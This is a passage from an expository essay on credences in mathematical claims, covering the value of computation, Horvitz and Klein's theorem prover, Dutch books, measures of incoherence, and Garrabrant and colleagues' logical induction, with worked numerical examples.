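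Their model makes this comparison possible by having the player choose a program instead of an answer. Running the program reduces the player's payoff by an amount that depends on the program and its input. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011) applies the model to decisions by a single person and extends the standard notion of the *value of information* to computation. The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before choosing. For a coherent reasoner, learning a theorem has no such value. Halpern and Pass avoid this by letting the reasoner believe that a number is not prime when it is, although they acknowledge that no possible state of the world matches that belief.

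### Thinking about whether to think

The rule "compute if c is less than 0.9V" assumes that the reasoner knows c. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) points out that in practice people don't know how long a program will take on a given input. Suppose the prize for naming a digit is still $10 and the computation will cost either $2 or $20, with equal probability. The reasoner has at least four options:

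- Guess at once, which is worth $1.
- Compute whatever it costs. The average cost is $11, so this loses $1 on average.
- Spend $2 on computing and guess if the program has not finished. Half the time this yields $8, and half the time it yields a $1 guess after $2 of wasted effort, for an average of $3.50.
- Find out the cost first, then compute if it is $2 and guess if it is $20. This averages $4.50, less whatever it costs to find out.

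Estimating the cost is worth up to $1 here, since it raises the average from $3.50 to $4.50. But calculating that figure also took time, and deciding beforehand whether to calculate it would have taken more. A reasoner who insisted on justifying every piece of thinking in advance would never begin.

This regress shows that a bounded reasoner must do some thinking without first calculating whether it is worthwhile. It doesn't show that allowing for the cost of thinking leads to a contradiction, as Savage suspected it might. The loss from skipping the calculation can be small. In the example, someone who always follows the third option, without thinking about it, does at most $1 worse on average than someone who finds out the cost for free.

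MacFie avoids the regress by assuming that whoever evaluates a method for assigning credences can carry out any analysis needed. He admits this isn't true of real people, but thinks including the evaluator's uncertainty would complicate the model too much. Halpern and Pass's player likewise chooses the best program for the game, with no penalty for the computation needed to choose it. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing methods from outside, but they don't help a person who has to stop thinking in the next minute.

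### Credence in a theorem while the prover is running

One practical solution is to do the metareasoning in advance, by recording how a program behaves on many similar problems. Horvitz and Klein (1995) did this for an automated theorem prover in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, to find out how confident one should be that a conclusion follows from some premises when the prover has run for a while without finishing.

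Their prover looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. Take the premises "A or B" and "not A" and the conclusion "B". The prover replaces the conclusion with its negation and lists three clauses:

1. A or B
2. not A
3. not B

A *path* consists of one item from each clause, and it is closed if it contains a contradiction. There are two paths here. The first contains both A and "not A", and the second contains both B and "not B". Since both paths are closed, the conclusion follows from the premises. An open path, which has no contradiction, would describe a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.

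The prover can stop as soon as it finds an open path, but to show that the conclusion follows, it has to close every path. It can close many at once. With 20 clauses of three items each, there are 3^20 paths, about 3.5 billion. If a contradiction appears by the fifth clause, the prover can discard all 14,348,907 paths that begin with the same five items. Horvitz and Klein count these as searched, so they always know what portion of the search is complete.

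Let p be the prior credence that the conclusion follows, and let q be the probability of searching a given portion without finding an open path when the conclusion does not follow. If the conclusion does follow, the prover is certain to get that far without finding one. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(the conclusion follows, given the search so far) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

This is the same calculation as for a number that keeps passing Rabin's test. Each stretch of search that finds no open path acts like another pass.

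To find p and q, Horvitz and Klein ran the prover on 750 random problems. Each problem had 20 clauses of three items, drawn from an alphabet of four symbols and each negated with probability 1/2. Every path was closed in 30% of the problems, so the prior is 0.3. In about 20% of the problems that had an open path, the prover still hadn't found one after 40% of the search. Putting 0.3 and 0.2 into the formula raises the credence that every path is closed from 0.3 to 0.68.

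They also tried reordering the items within each clause before starting. When open paths existed, the prover then failed to find any in the first 40% of the search in only 8% of cases, so finding none by that point raises the credence to 0.84. Reordering makes an unsuccessful search stronger evidence, because the prover would probably have found any open path by then, but it doesn't change which conclusions follow.

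Assuming that open paths are scattered independently would have given very different figures. If n open paths were scattered this way, the chance of missing them all in the first 40% of the search would be about 0.6^n. That chance is about 0.2 for three open paths, but a problem of this kind that has any open paths typically has thousands. They lie in clusters, because paths that begin with the same items tend to close or stay open together. Horvitz and Klein recognize this dependence and suggest treating groups of similar paths as the independent units. Their calculations use the measured frequencies, which don't require assuming independence.

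Suppose a bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the conclusion follows. At the start, with a credence of 0.3, the reasoner should refuse it. After 40% of the search, with a credence of 0.68, they should expect to gain 8 cents by accepting.

The reasoner could also search further before deciding. Suppose another stretch of search would reduce q from 0.2 to 0.1. The prover would then have about a 16% chance of finding an open path, which would save the reasoner the 60 cents. If it finds none, they will accept the bet as before. The extra search is therefore worth about 9.5 cents, and they should do it only if the delay costs less than that. Horvitz and Klein call this value minus the cost of delay the *net expected value of computation*. Protos, an earlier system for urgent medical decisions, used the same principle and kept narrowing the range for a critical probability until the net value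 of further computation was no longer positive. It then recommended an action.

Calculating this value takes time too. Horvitz and Klein say that the calculation must either be easy or use results prepared beforehand, and that researchers usually keep it easy by looking only a short way ahead. This shortcut can make a reasoner stop too soon. If someone asks only whether the next second of work on a remote digit will improve their guess, they will never start, because their credence in each possible digit stays at 0.1 until the computation is nearly finished.

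The experiment shows that a reasoner can move from 0.3 to 0.68 by a clear rule before any proof is complete. It doesn't show that the rule is needed for problems like these, because four symbols have only 16 true-false combinations, and checking them all would settle every problem almost instantly. On problems too large for that, many of the searches would never finish, so one would have to extrapolate p and q from smaller problems instead of measuring them directly.

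To use the method, one must also know the size of the whole search. Horvitz and Klein explain that this is hard to determine when the premises contain "all" and "some", because the search can keep growing. Most mathematical conjectures are of this kind, so no one can say what fraction of the search for a proof of the twin prime conjecture is complete.

### A Dutch book for anyone who knows the digit

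A reasoner who stops early and quotes an intermediate price can lose money to anyone who kept computing. In Bruno de Finetti's version of the Dutch book argument, a bookie announces prices and a gambler decides how much to buy or sell at those prices. Suppose the bookie prices a $1 bet on each possible value of a remote digit at 10 cents, and the gambler has computed the digit and found a 7. The gambler buys the bet on 7, gaining 90 cents, and sells the bookie the other nine bets for 10 cents each, gaining another 90 cents, so the bookie loses $1.80 in total.

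This is a Dutch book in the strict sense because the digit is the same in every possible world, so the bookie loses in all of them. Any price strictly between $0 and $1 exposes the bookie to a sure loss in the same way. Quoting separate prices for buying and selling doesn't help much. A bookie who buys at 5 cents and sells at 15 still loses 85 cents on the bet on 7. Without knowing the digit, the bookie can be safe only by buying at $0 and selling at $1, which amounts to refusing to bet.

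Eells pointed out that such a loss does not by itself make the bookie irrational. One can separate good credences from bad ones by measuring how incoherent the reasoner is, or by limiting what the gambler can compute.

### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent. They object that theories such as Gaifman's, which relax coherence enough to permit this uncertainty, don't match how people actually reason and don't explain how to make decisions. They propose keeping the usual rules and measuring how far someone departs from them. Rounding probabilities to either ten or two decimal places can make them incoherent, but rounding to two makes them more incoherent.

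The size of a sure loss is not a good measure on its own, because the gambler can double it by doubling the stakes. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide it by what they call the *escrow*, which grows with the stakes. One choice of escrow is the sum of what the bookie could lose on each bet separately. If the bookie is the reasoner with credences of 0.7 in "prg(7) = 0" and 0.6 in "prg(7) = 1", it pays $1.30 for the two bets and is certain to lose 30 cents, so the rate of loss is 0.30/1.30, or about 0.23.

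This choice works badly for a single mathematical fact. Someone who sells a dollar bet on a true theorem for 99 cents is certain to lose one cent, which is also the most they could lose, so their rate is 1. Selling it for 10 cents also gives a rate of 1. Such cases require a *neutral* escrow, which is the size of the stake. The degree of incoherence is then the distance between the credence and the truth value. A credence of 0.1 that a digit is a 7 has a degree of incoherence of 0.9 if the digit is a 7 and 0.1 if it isn't.

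Measuring incoherence is useful because it lets an incoherent reasoner ask how to avoid making things worse. Suppose the reasoner with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 has to price a new bet, which pays 20 cents if prg(7) prints 0 and 80 cents if it prints 1. Multiplying each payment by its credence gives 0.7 × 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 62 cents. This is too high, because the credences add up to 1.3. Seidenfeld and colleagues give a rule for this situation:

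1. Take the excess over 1, which is 0.3.
2. Subtract 0.3 times the largest payment from 62 cents to get the lowest acceptable price, 38 cents.
3. Subtract 0.3 times the smallest payment from 62 cents to get the highest, 56 cents.

Any price from 38 to 56 cents leaves the rate of sure loss at 0.23, and a price outside that range lets the gambler increase it. (If either limit falls outside the range of possible payments, the smallest or largest payment replaces it.) Scaling the two credences down so that they add up to 1 gives a price of about 48 cents, within the range. If the original credences add up to 1, the range shrinks to a single price, the ordinary expected value.

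Suppose a reasoner has credences of 0.4 that a program prints 0, 0.2 that it prints 1 and 0.3 that it runs forever. These add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so they are incoherent. Someone offers the reasoner a conditional bet that the program prints 0, which is cancelled if the program runs forever. The usual formula for conditional probability gives a price of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that setting the price this way never adds to the incoherence. Incoherent reasoners therefore have a reason to use Bayes' rule, even though the standard argument for it assumes coherence.

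They also show that using Bayes' rule can remove the incoherence in the long run. Suppose someone gives some weight to every possible value of an unknown quantity and has coherent credences about what they would observe given each value. If different values lead to different patterns of observation, and the observations are independent repetitions, then with probability 1 the credences concentrate on the true value and the neutral measure of incoherence approaches 0.

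This applies to the random points in a circle. Someone who knows that the proportion landing in the square is 2/π, but spreads their credence evenly from 0 to 1, expects a proportion of 0.5. Their incoherence is the distance from 0.5 to 2/π, about 0.137. After 10,000 points, the distance is typically about 0.005. Because they admit to being incoherent from the start, they no longer need a Stooge to hide the connection with pi.

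The convergence result requires observations whose probabilities depend on the fact in question. Random points and random bases provide such observations, but an unfinished computation of a distant digit of pi does not. The theory also does not settle how long someone should keep computing, because its measure of incoherence does not include the time spent.

### Judging a method over many questions

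MacFie's objection to assessing a single question applies to degrees of incoherence as well as to penalties, because the distance is smallest for whoever gives the truth value itself, even by a lucky guess. The same problem arises in Halpern and Pass's *Game Theory with Costly Computation*. If the number the player receives is fixed, the best program outputs the right answer without computing anything, as though the player had played often enough to know it.

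Minimizing the average distance over many digits does not lead to a credence of 0.1. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a fixed credence x in "this digit is a 7" has an average distance of 0.1(1 − x) + 0.9x, which equals 0.1 + 0.8x and is smallest at x = 0. A reasoner who minimized this average would become certain that no digit is a 7 and, by the same argument, that no digit is an 8 or a 9.

A *strictly proper* scoring rule avoids this result. Let B(1, x) be the penalty for a credence of x in a true claim and B(0, x) the penalty for the same credence in a false one. The rule is strictly proper if, for every y from 0 to 1, the expected penalty

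y × B(1, x) + (1 − y) × B(0, x)

is smallest when x = y and for no other x. A reasoner who thinks the claim has a chance y of being true then does best by reporting y. The Brier score, which squares the distance, is strictly proper. The plain distance is not, because it favours 0 whenever y is below 1/2 and 1 whenever y is above it.

Of the first 100 decimals of pi, eight are 7s and 49 are odd. The table compares several ways of assigning a credence to "this decimal is a 7" for each place.

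| Credence that the decimal is a 7 | Average Brier penalty | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every decimal | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 for every decimal | 0.074 | 0.164 |
| 0.5 for every decimal | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 if it is odd, 0 if it is even | 0.068 | 0.146 |
| 1 if it is a 7, 0 if it is not | 0 | 0 |

A credence of 0.1 gets a lower, and so better, Brier score than 0 or 0.5. Working out only whether each decimal is odd or even also improves the score, and computing the decimals gives the lowest score. The benefit of the computation is the drop from 0.074 to 0, which a reasoner can weigh against the resources the computation uses.

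A program could also reach 0 by storing the hundred answers, so a test of a hundred questions can't rule out memorization. MacFie therefore considers infinite families of questions, fixes a limit on computing time, and looks for the method with the best average score within that limit. The ranking depends on how often each question comes up, which the evaluator has to specify.

### Limiting what the gambler can compute

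The other response to the Dutch book keeps the betting game but admits only gamblers who work within a time limit. Suppose a bookie charges 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a particular digit of pi is a 7, and offers these bets only on digits too remote for any admitted gambler to compute. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a gambler who buys every bet breaks even on average. To profit steadily, the gambler needs a quick rule for finding positions where 7s are more or less common than that, and nobody knows of one.

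The price is worse for the altered version of pi with 7s at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because a gambler who buys only at those positions gains 90 cents every time with almost no computation. Limiting how much the gamblers can compute therefore separates the reasonable price from the unreasonable one, although both are incoherent.

MacFie describes a market of this kind for questions written as strings of binary digits. A seller sets prices by a fixed method, and a buyer chooses how much of each bet to buy or sell. He adds up the buyer's gains over all questions of length n. The prices admit *arbitrage* if some buyer within the time limit doesn't lose at any length and makes a profit at infinitely many. MacFie says current mathematics doesn't settle whether a seller can avoid arbitrage.

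He does report one discouraging result, for the problem of deciding whether some combination of truth values makes every clause in a given set true. Horvitz and Klein's prover solves small cases of this problem. If the seller and the buyers must all work in polynomial time, then for any method of setting prices, some buyer can make more than a fixed positive amount at infinitely many lengths, unless the problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt.

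The result is less damaging than it sounds because the buyer may use more time than the seller, as long as both amounts are polynomial, and may lose money at other lengths. A bookie could accept occasional losses to such a buyer if the buyer's total winnings stayed limited. Logical induction has a similar requirement, since it rules out only efficient strategies that can win an unlimited amount while risking a bounded amount.

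## How logical induction handles the examples

Logical induction bases a general standard for credences on the contest between a reasoner and time-limited gamblers. In this theory, published by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, the reasoner states a credence in every sentence each day, forever. Each credence is that day's price for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and anyone may buy or sell shares at that price.

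### Prices, proofs and traders

The reasoner has to write its prices down. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why with the sentence "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", where the row of 1s is long. Anyone can settle it by counting the 1s, but they don't know the answer until they do. A written price records what the reasoner believes today rather than what it could work out with more effort.

A *deductive process* runs alongside the reasoner and publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process is reliable but slow, and the reasoner tries to assign probabilities to sentences well before the process reaches them.

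*Traders* bet against the reasoner. On day n, a trader has time polynomial in n to write its orders. The orders may depend on the prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the number of shares traded.

Many shares stay unsettled for a long time, so the theory needs a way to value them in the meantime. A *plausible world* on day n is any way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published by that day true. A trader *exploits* the prices if the value of its holdings, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

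Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, the process proves it on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible world the shares are worthless. From day 10 on, they are worth a dollar each in every plausible world, and each new share brings a profit of 50 cents. The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its profit grows without limit, so these prices don't form a logical inductor.

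Valuing shares this way also gives meaning to some bets that nobody can ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but don't prove or refute either statement on its own. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the process proves "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, although neither bet will ever pay out.

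### Finding prices that leave nothing to exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices at which all of them combined have almost nothing to gain:

1. List the traders. No program can tell in general which other programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k.
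2. Give each trader a budget. For every whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down its trades so that the copy can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. Combine all the copies into one firm, multiplying the trades of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b). The possible losses of all the copies then add up to at most $2.
4. On day n, choose prices at which the firm's trades gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences are true. Over all days together, the firm gains less than $1.

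The last step relies on the continuity of the orders. Consider a rule that raises the price of any sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of any it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that if the rule is continuous, it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions in turn until one is close enough.

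If some trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies would gain without limit, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that gain while losing at most $2 on everything else. The firm would then gain without limit too, but its total gain is below $1, so no such trader exists. In a comment on Yuan's essay, Oscar Cunningham points out that the firm is not itself an efficient trader. The argument still holds, because it only needs a program that can simulate the firm.

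By the same reasoning, the kth trader's copy with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 20th trader on the list, with a budget of $1, this limit is about $6.3 million. If each wrongly priced share yields 10 cents, the copy can profit from more than 60 million of them before reaching the limit.

### The digits of pi

Let the nth claim be that the 10^n-th decimal of pi is a 7, so that the 100th claim concerns the 10^100th decimal. Using the nth decimal instead would not work. A trader can compute n decimals of pi in polynomial time, so the price of the nth claim on day n would have to approach 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

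Suppose that a tenth of the claims are true and that a share in the nth claim costs 20 cents on day n. A trader who sells one share in each claim collects 20 cents per share and pays out a dollar on each true one, for an average gain of 10 cents per share. If the price were always 5 cents, a buyer would gain an average of 5 cents per share. Only a price that approaches 10 cents leaves nothing to gain in the long run.

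The trader can't sell a share every day, though, because it must limit its risk. Suppose the process settles the nth claim on day 10^n. By day 100 it has settled two claims, and the trader has sold shares in 98 others. In one plausible world all 98 digits are 7s, and the trader has lost 80 cents on each, or $78.40. This possible loss keeps growing, so the trader doesn't count as exploiting the prices. It has to sell a share, wait until the process has settled that claim, and then sell another. It will trade very rarely, but it can keep trading forever, so its gains still have no limit.

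A patient trader profits only if 7s also make up a tenth of the digits it bets on. The theorem therefore requires the claims to be *pseudorandom*. Whenever a trader's method uses the prices so far and polynomial-time computation to pick out infinitely many of the claims, the proportion of true claims among them must approach the same number p. (The exact definition also lets a method give claims fractional weights.) If so, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches p. As with the irreducible patterns of the Benford test, the condition is plausible for remote digits of pi, but nobody has proved it.

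Because traders can see the prices, the condition also depends on the program that sets them. A program that runs long enough to compute the 10^n-th decimal by day n might reveal the digit through its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using the digit at position Ack(n, n), which is vastly further out. The price of each claim about such a digit stays near 0.1 only while the digit is too hard to compute. Once the process settles the claim, the price moves to 0 or 1.

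Some sequences of claims have no stable frequency of truth for credences to match. Suppose one remote digit decides the first claim, a second digit decides the next 10, a third the next 100, and so on. Every claim in a block is true if the block's digit is even and false if it is odd. When a block ends, it contains at least 90% of the claims so far. The proportion of true claims therefore keeps swinging between at least 0.9 and at most 0.1, as long as both even and odd digits keep turning up.

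A credence of 0.5 in each claim still seems right, even though its track record would look terrible most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger theorem that covers this case, because it requires a stable frequency only in selections sparse enough for earlier claims to be settled before many new ones come up. Such a selection takes only a few claims from each block, and about half of the selected claims are true if the digits behave as expected.

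The theory is less useful for primality. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test that determines with certainty whether a number is prime. Traders can therefore settle "2^n − 593 is prime" by day n, so its price must approach the truth. The credence of 1/63 that 2^400 − 593 is prime is appropriate for someone with less time than these traders. One could limit the traders to, say, n² steps, which Garrabrant and colleagues say would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. They chose polynomial time largely because it is mathematically convenient.

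### Outputs that exclude each other

Suppose the program prg always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this for all inputs at once. For any particular input n, running the program yields a proof. Say the process needs 2^n days to find it.

A trader can still profit if "prg(n) prints 0, 1 or 2" costs less than 99 cents on day n for infinitely many n. It buys a share, waits for the proof, collects at least a cent of profit, then looks for the next cheap share. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach 1, although the proof is still nearly 2^n days away. The same holds for any series of theorems that a program can list quickly, however long their proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who kept receiving unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next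 one before he had a proof.

The prices of the claims that prg(n) prints 0, that it prints 1 and that it prints 2 must have a sum that approaches 1, though the individual prices need not be near 0 or 1. If the sum were $1.30 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell one share in each claim without knowing the output, collect $1.30, and pay out $1 when the program finished.

The theorem extends to any linear inequality that holds between the truth values of quickly listed sentences. If exactly three of every seven claims are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3, even when nobody can tell which three are true. If one program prints 0 whenever another reports an error, the price of "the first prints 0" is eventually at least the price of "the second reports an error", up to an error that shrinks to zero.

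Every logical inductor satisfies inductive coherence, but inductive coherence alone allows prices of 0.99 and 0.01 for two outputs that nobody can predict. Logical induction rules out those prices in the long run if each output occurs half the time and the sequence is pseudorandom, because a trader could repeatedly sell the overpriced claim.

### Final prices and programs that never halt

The price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 30 cents and rose above 70 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 40 cents each time. The trader would never need to hold more than one share, so its risk would be limited.

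This holds for any order of proofs that a program can generate, even if the program uses the prices to select each proof. Demski's adversary could make a mathematician's credence rise and fall forever by choosing which theorems to show. It can't do this to a logical inductor, but it may still cause large swings in the inductor's credences for a long time.

The final prices are coherent, so every theorem ends up at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. A sentence that the axioms leave open ends up strictly in between. Its price can't fall to 0 because a trader with a dollar could then exploit the prices by spending 50 cents on a share when the price drops to 1/2, 25 cents on another when it drops to 1/4, and so on. The trader would own more and more shares without ever spending more than a dollar, and each share would be worth a dollar in some plausible world, since the axioms never refute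 the sentence.

These results apply to programs that may never halt. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Take a list of programs that another program can write out quickly, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The table shows the conditions a logical inductor's prices must meet.

| The listed programs | Price of "the nth program halts" | Price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" |
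|---|---|---|
| All halt | Approaches 1 on day n | Depends on the programs and on f |
| All provably run forever | Approaches 0 on day n | Approaches 0 |
| All run forever, but the axioms can't prove it | Each program's final price stays above 0 | Approaches 0 |

The last row applies even if nobody could run the program for f(n) steps. The process will eventually refute each claim that the program halts within f(n) steps, so a trader could profit by selling any that stayed overpriced. The reasoner never becomes certain that the program runs forever, but it stops expecting the program to halt within f(n) steps, for any computable function f.

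A similar example is the claim that no proof of at most f(n) characters derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor's credence in this claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows. But its credence in "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, converges to a value below 1, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove it. Logical inductors therefore lack Gaifman inductivity, one of the properties that Sawin and Demski showed no computable method can combine.

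### A sentence about its own price

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so arithmetic can express claims about them. Let S be the sentence "the price of S on day n is less than 80 cents". A share of S is worth a dollar if the price on day n is below 80 cents, since S is then true, and nothing otherwise. It seems that any price the inductor names will be badly wrong.

Logical induction permits only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. This rules out a trader that buys at every price below 80 cents and sells at every price from 80 cents up. Such a trader would trade at every price, and its order would jump at 80 cents. A permitted trader might buy one share at any price up to 79 cents and sell one at any price from 81 cents up. As the price rises from 79 to 81 cents, its purchase would shrink steadily to nothing at 80 cents and then turn into a sale.

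There is one such sentence for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents, eventually so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 80 cents it is on. Each sentence is true if its price that day is below 80 cents, and the proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often. A credence of 0.8 therefore fits how often the sentences are true, even though each one is easy to settle once its day is over and somebody has computed the price precisely enough.

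The reasoner also learns to predict its own prices. If the price of a claim on day n is clearly above 70 cents, then the price on that day of "this claim costs more than 70 cents today" approaches a dollar as n grows. The price of a claim today also approaches the price the reasoner expects it to have at a specified later date. Otherwise traders could profit by buying shares they expected to rise in price and selling them later.

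### What the theory does not fix

All these guarantees concern the long run, and none of them determines the price of a particular claim on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days. Their example is setting every price on day 23 to 0. Someone could also set the price of "the 10^100th decimal of pi is a 7" to 0.97 every day for a trillion years, and the result would still be a logical inductor.

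The theorem on pseudorandom claims implies that, for any margin of error, the price of the nth claim on day n eventually stays within that margin of 0.1, but it puts no bound on how long this takes. Until then, the prices can violate even simple rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner whose prices on day 17 are 0.12 for "A and B" but only 0.01 for B. The usual formula would make the probability of A given B equal to 12, so they cap such values at 1.

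A better algorithm could not remove this weakness entirely. No program can compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence A is a theorem:

1. Search for a proof of A.
2. At the same time, take smaller and smaller margins. For each one, compute the deadline by which A's price should have come within that margin of 1 if A is a theorem, and look for a later day on which it has not.
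3. If A is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds. If it isn't, its final price is below 1, so for a small enough margin the price misses its deadline.

One of the two searches would always succeed, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic. This limit applies to a single schedule of deadlines for all theorems. Someone might still be able to prove useful deadlines for a narrower family, such as claims about the digits of pi.

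The algorithm is also too slow to use in practice. Each day it searches through lists of prices and checks the firm's gains under every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades. With only 300 sentences, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues say they aimed for clear theory, and that the running time isn't well defined until someone specifies the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

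Logical induction also doesn't determine which computations are worth doing. Savage's bettor wants to know whether computing one digit is worth the effort. A logical inductor revises its prices as the deductive process publishes theorems, but it can't direct computation towards the digit on which the bet depends, or stop when further work is no longer worthwhile. The net expected value of computation, which Horvitz and Klein used with their theorem prover, does address this question.

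### Impossible premises

In standard logic, any statement follows from the assumption that Fermat's last theorem is false, because the theorem is true. Mathematicians draw a more informative conclusion from that assumption, that there would be an elliptic curve (a certain kind of cubic curve) that is not modular, which means that it lacks a particular link to another area of number theory. The proof of the theorem shows that a counterexample would produce such a curve and that no such curve exists.

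A logical inductor can give a sensible answer while the premise still has a positive price. Suppose "Fermat's last theorem is false" costs 0.2 cents and "Fermat's last theorem is false and some elliptic curve is not modular" costs 0.19 cents. The price of "some elliptic curve is not modular", conditional on the theorem being false, is then 0.19/0.2, or 0.95.

But traders have little reason to keep this ratio sensible. If the second sentence cost only 0.01 cents, the conditional price would be 0.05, although the share would be mispriced by less than a fifth of a cent. Correcting an absurd ratio becomes less profitable as the price of the premise approaches 0. When that price reaches 0, Garrabrant and colleagues define every price conditional on the premise as 1, so the claim that a non-modular curve exists and the claim that none exists both get a conditional price of 1.

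*Logical Induction* proves that the prices conditional on a premise form a logical inductor for the axioms together with that premise. This is a strong result when the premise is consistent with the axioms, because all the other theorems then apply to the conditional prices. If the premise contradicts the axioms, the result holds trivially. For example, once the deductive process has proved Fermat's last theorem, there is no plausible world in which the premise that the theorem is false holds. Traders' holdings are valued only in plausible worlds, so they then have no value that could grow, and no trader exploits the conditional prices, whatever they are.

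The problem also arises in decision-making. A deterministic program choosing between two actions may consider what would happen if it took each one, although only one choice is logically possible. Garrabrant and colleagues list reasonable answers to such questions among their seventeen features of good reasoning, but they say it is unclear how far their own algorithm provides them. They say it is also unclear how far the algorithm can count old evidence in favor of a new theory, as when Mercury's orbit, already known, supported general relativity.

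### How much one criterion explains

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed logical inductors to have only two features: a program can compute the prices, and no efficient trader can exploit them. They argue for this criterion on the ground that ten other features from the literature follow from it, including coherence in the limit, calibration and learning from frequencies. They compare this with the way the probability axioms follow from avoiding a Dutch book.

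The algorithm that passes the Benford test learns frequencies, but its credences aren't necessarily coherent. Inductive coherence relates credences to each other but doesn't account for frequencies. Logical induction achieves both, without 0.1 or the rule about exclusive outputs being written into its definition. It also explains why the two belong together, since traders can profit when either is violated.

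However, the ten features all come from the same long-run condition and share its main weakness, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence that the theory gives the right credence today. The comparison with the Dutch book argument is also imperfect, because that argument applies to particular prices that someone is offering now. A logical inductor can offer 70 cents for "prg(7) = 0" and 60 cents for "prg(7) = 1" on the same day, and be certain to lose 30 cents. Criticising those two prices still requires something like Hacking's bookmaker, who knows only what the reasoner knows.

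David Corfield raised a different objection in the comments on Yuan's essay. He thinks that one of the most interesting questions in the field is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, and he expects logical induction to say little about it. In his view the most important source is analogy. One of his examples is Leonhard Euler's treatment of (sin x)/x, which equals 0 at π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on:

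1. A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is the product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r.
2. Euler treated (sin x)/x as if it were such a polynomial and wrote it as (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)….
3. Multiplying this out gives an x² term of −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …).
4. The known series for (sin x)/x begins 1 − x²/6, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … should equal π²/6.

The result is correct, but nobody had shown that an infinite series can be factored like a polynomial. Karl Weierstrass later proved a theorem that justified the step. Corfield asks what about the resemblance made Euler expect the step to work.

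Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor detects any analogy that an efficient program can detect. If two series of claims from different fields can be listed quickly, and corresponding claims are usually both true or both false, the prices in one field will come to reflect the prices in the other. He added that if mathematicians have a mental procedure that repeatedly produces good guesses, a polynomial-time trader could presumably use it, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as those guesses.

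The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies consist of two neatly matched series of claims. Benson-Tilsen's second reply avoids that difficulty, but it depends on a procedure that makes good guesses repeatedly. It doesn't determine how confident Euler should have been the first time he factored an infinite series. The shorter paper acknowledges that the algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent. Both papers open by asking how much Zhang's theorem on gaps between primes should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture, but their criterion doesn't give a figure.

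### Rival formalisms

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, also judges a reasoner against efficient competitors, but these competitors make estimates instead of trades. The questions are drawn at random from a specified distribution. For example, a question might ask whether a randomly chosen number of a given length has some property. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator improves on its average squared error by more than a small margin, which shrinks at a stated rate as the questions get larger. Kosoy and Appel show that such estimates behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities.

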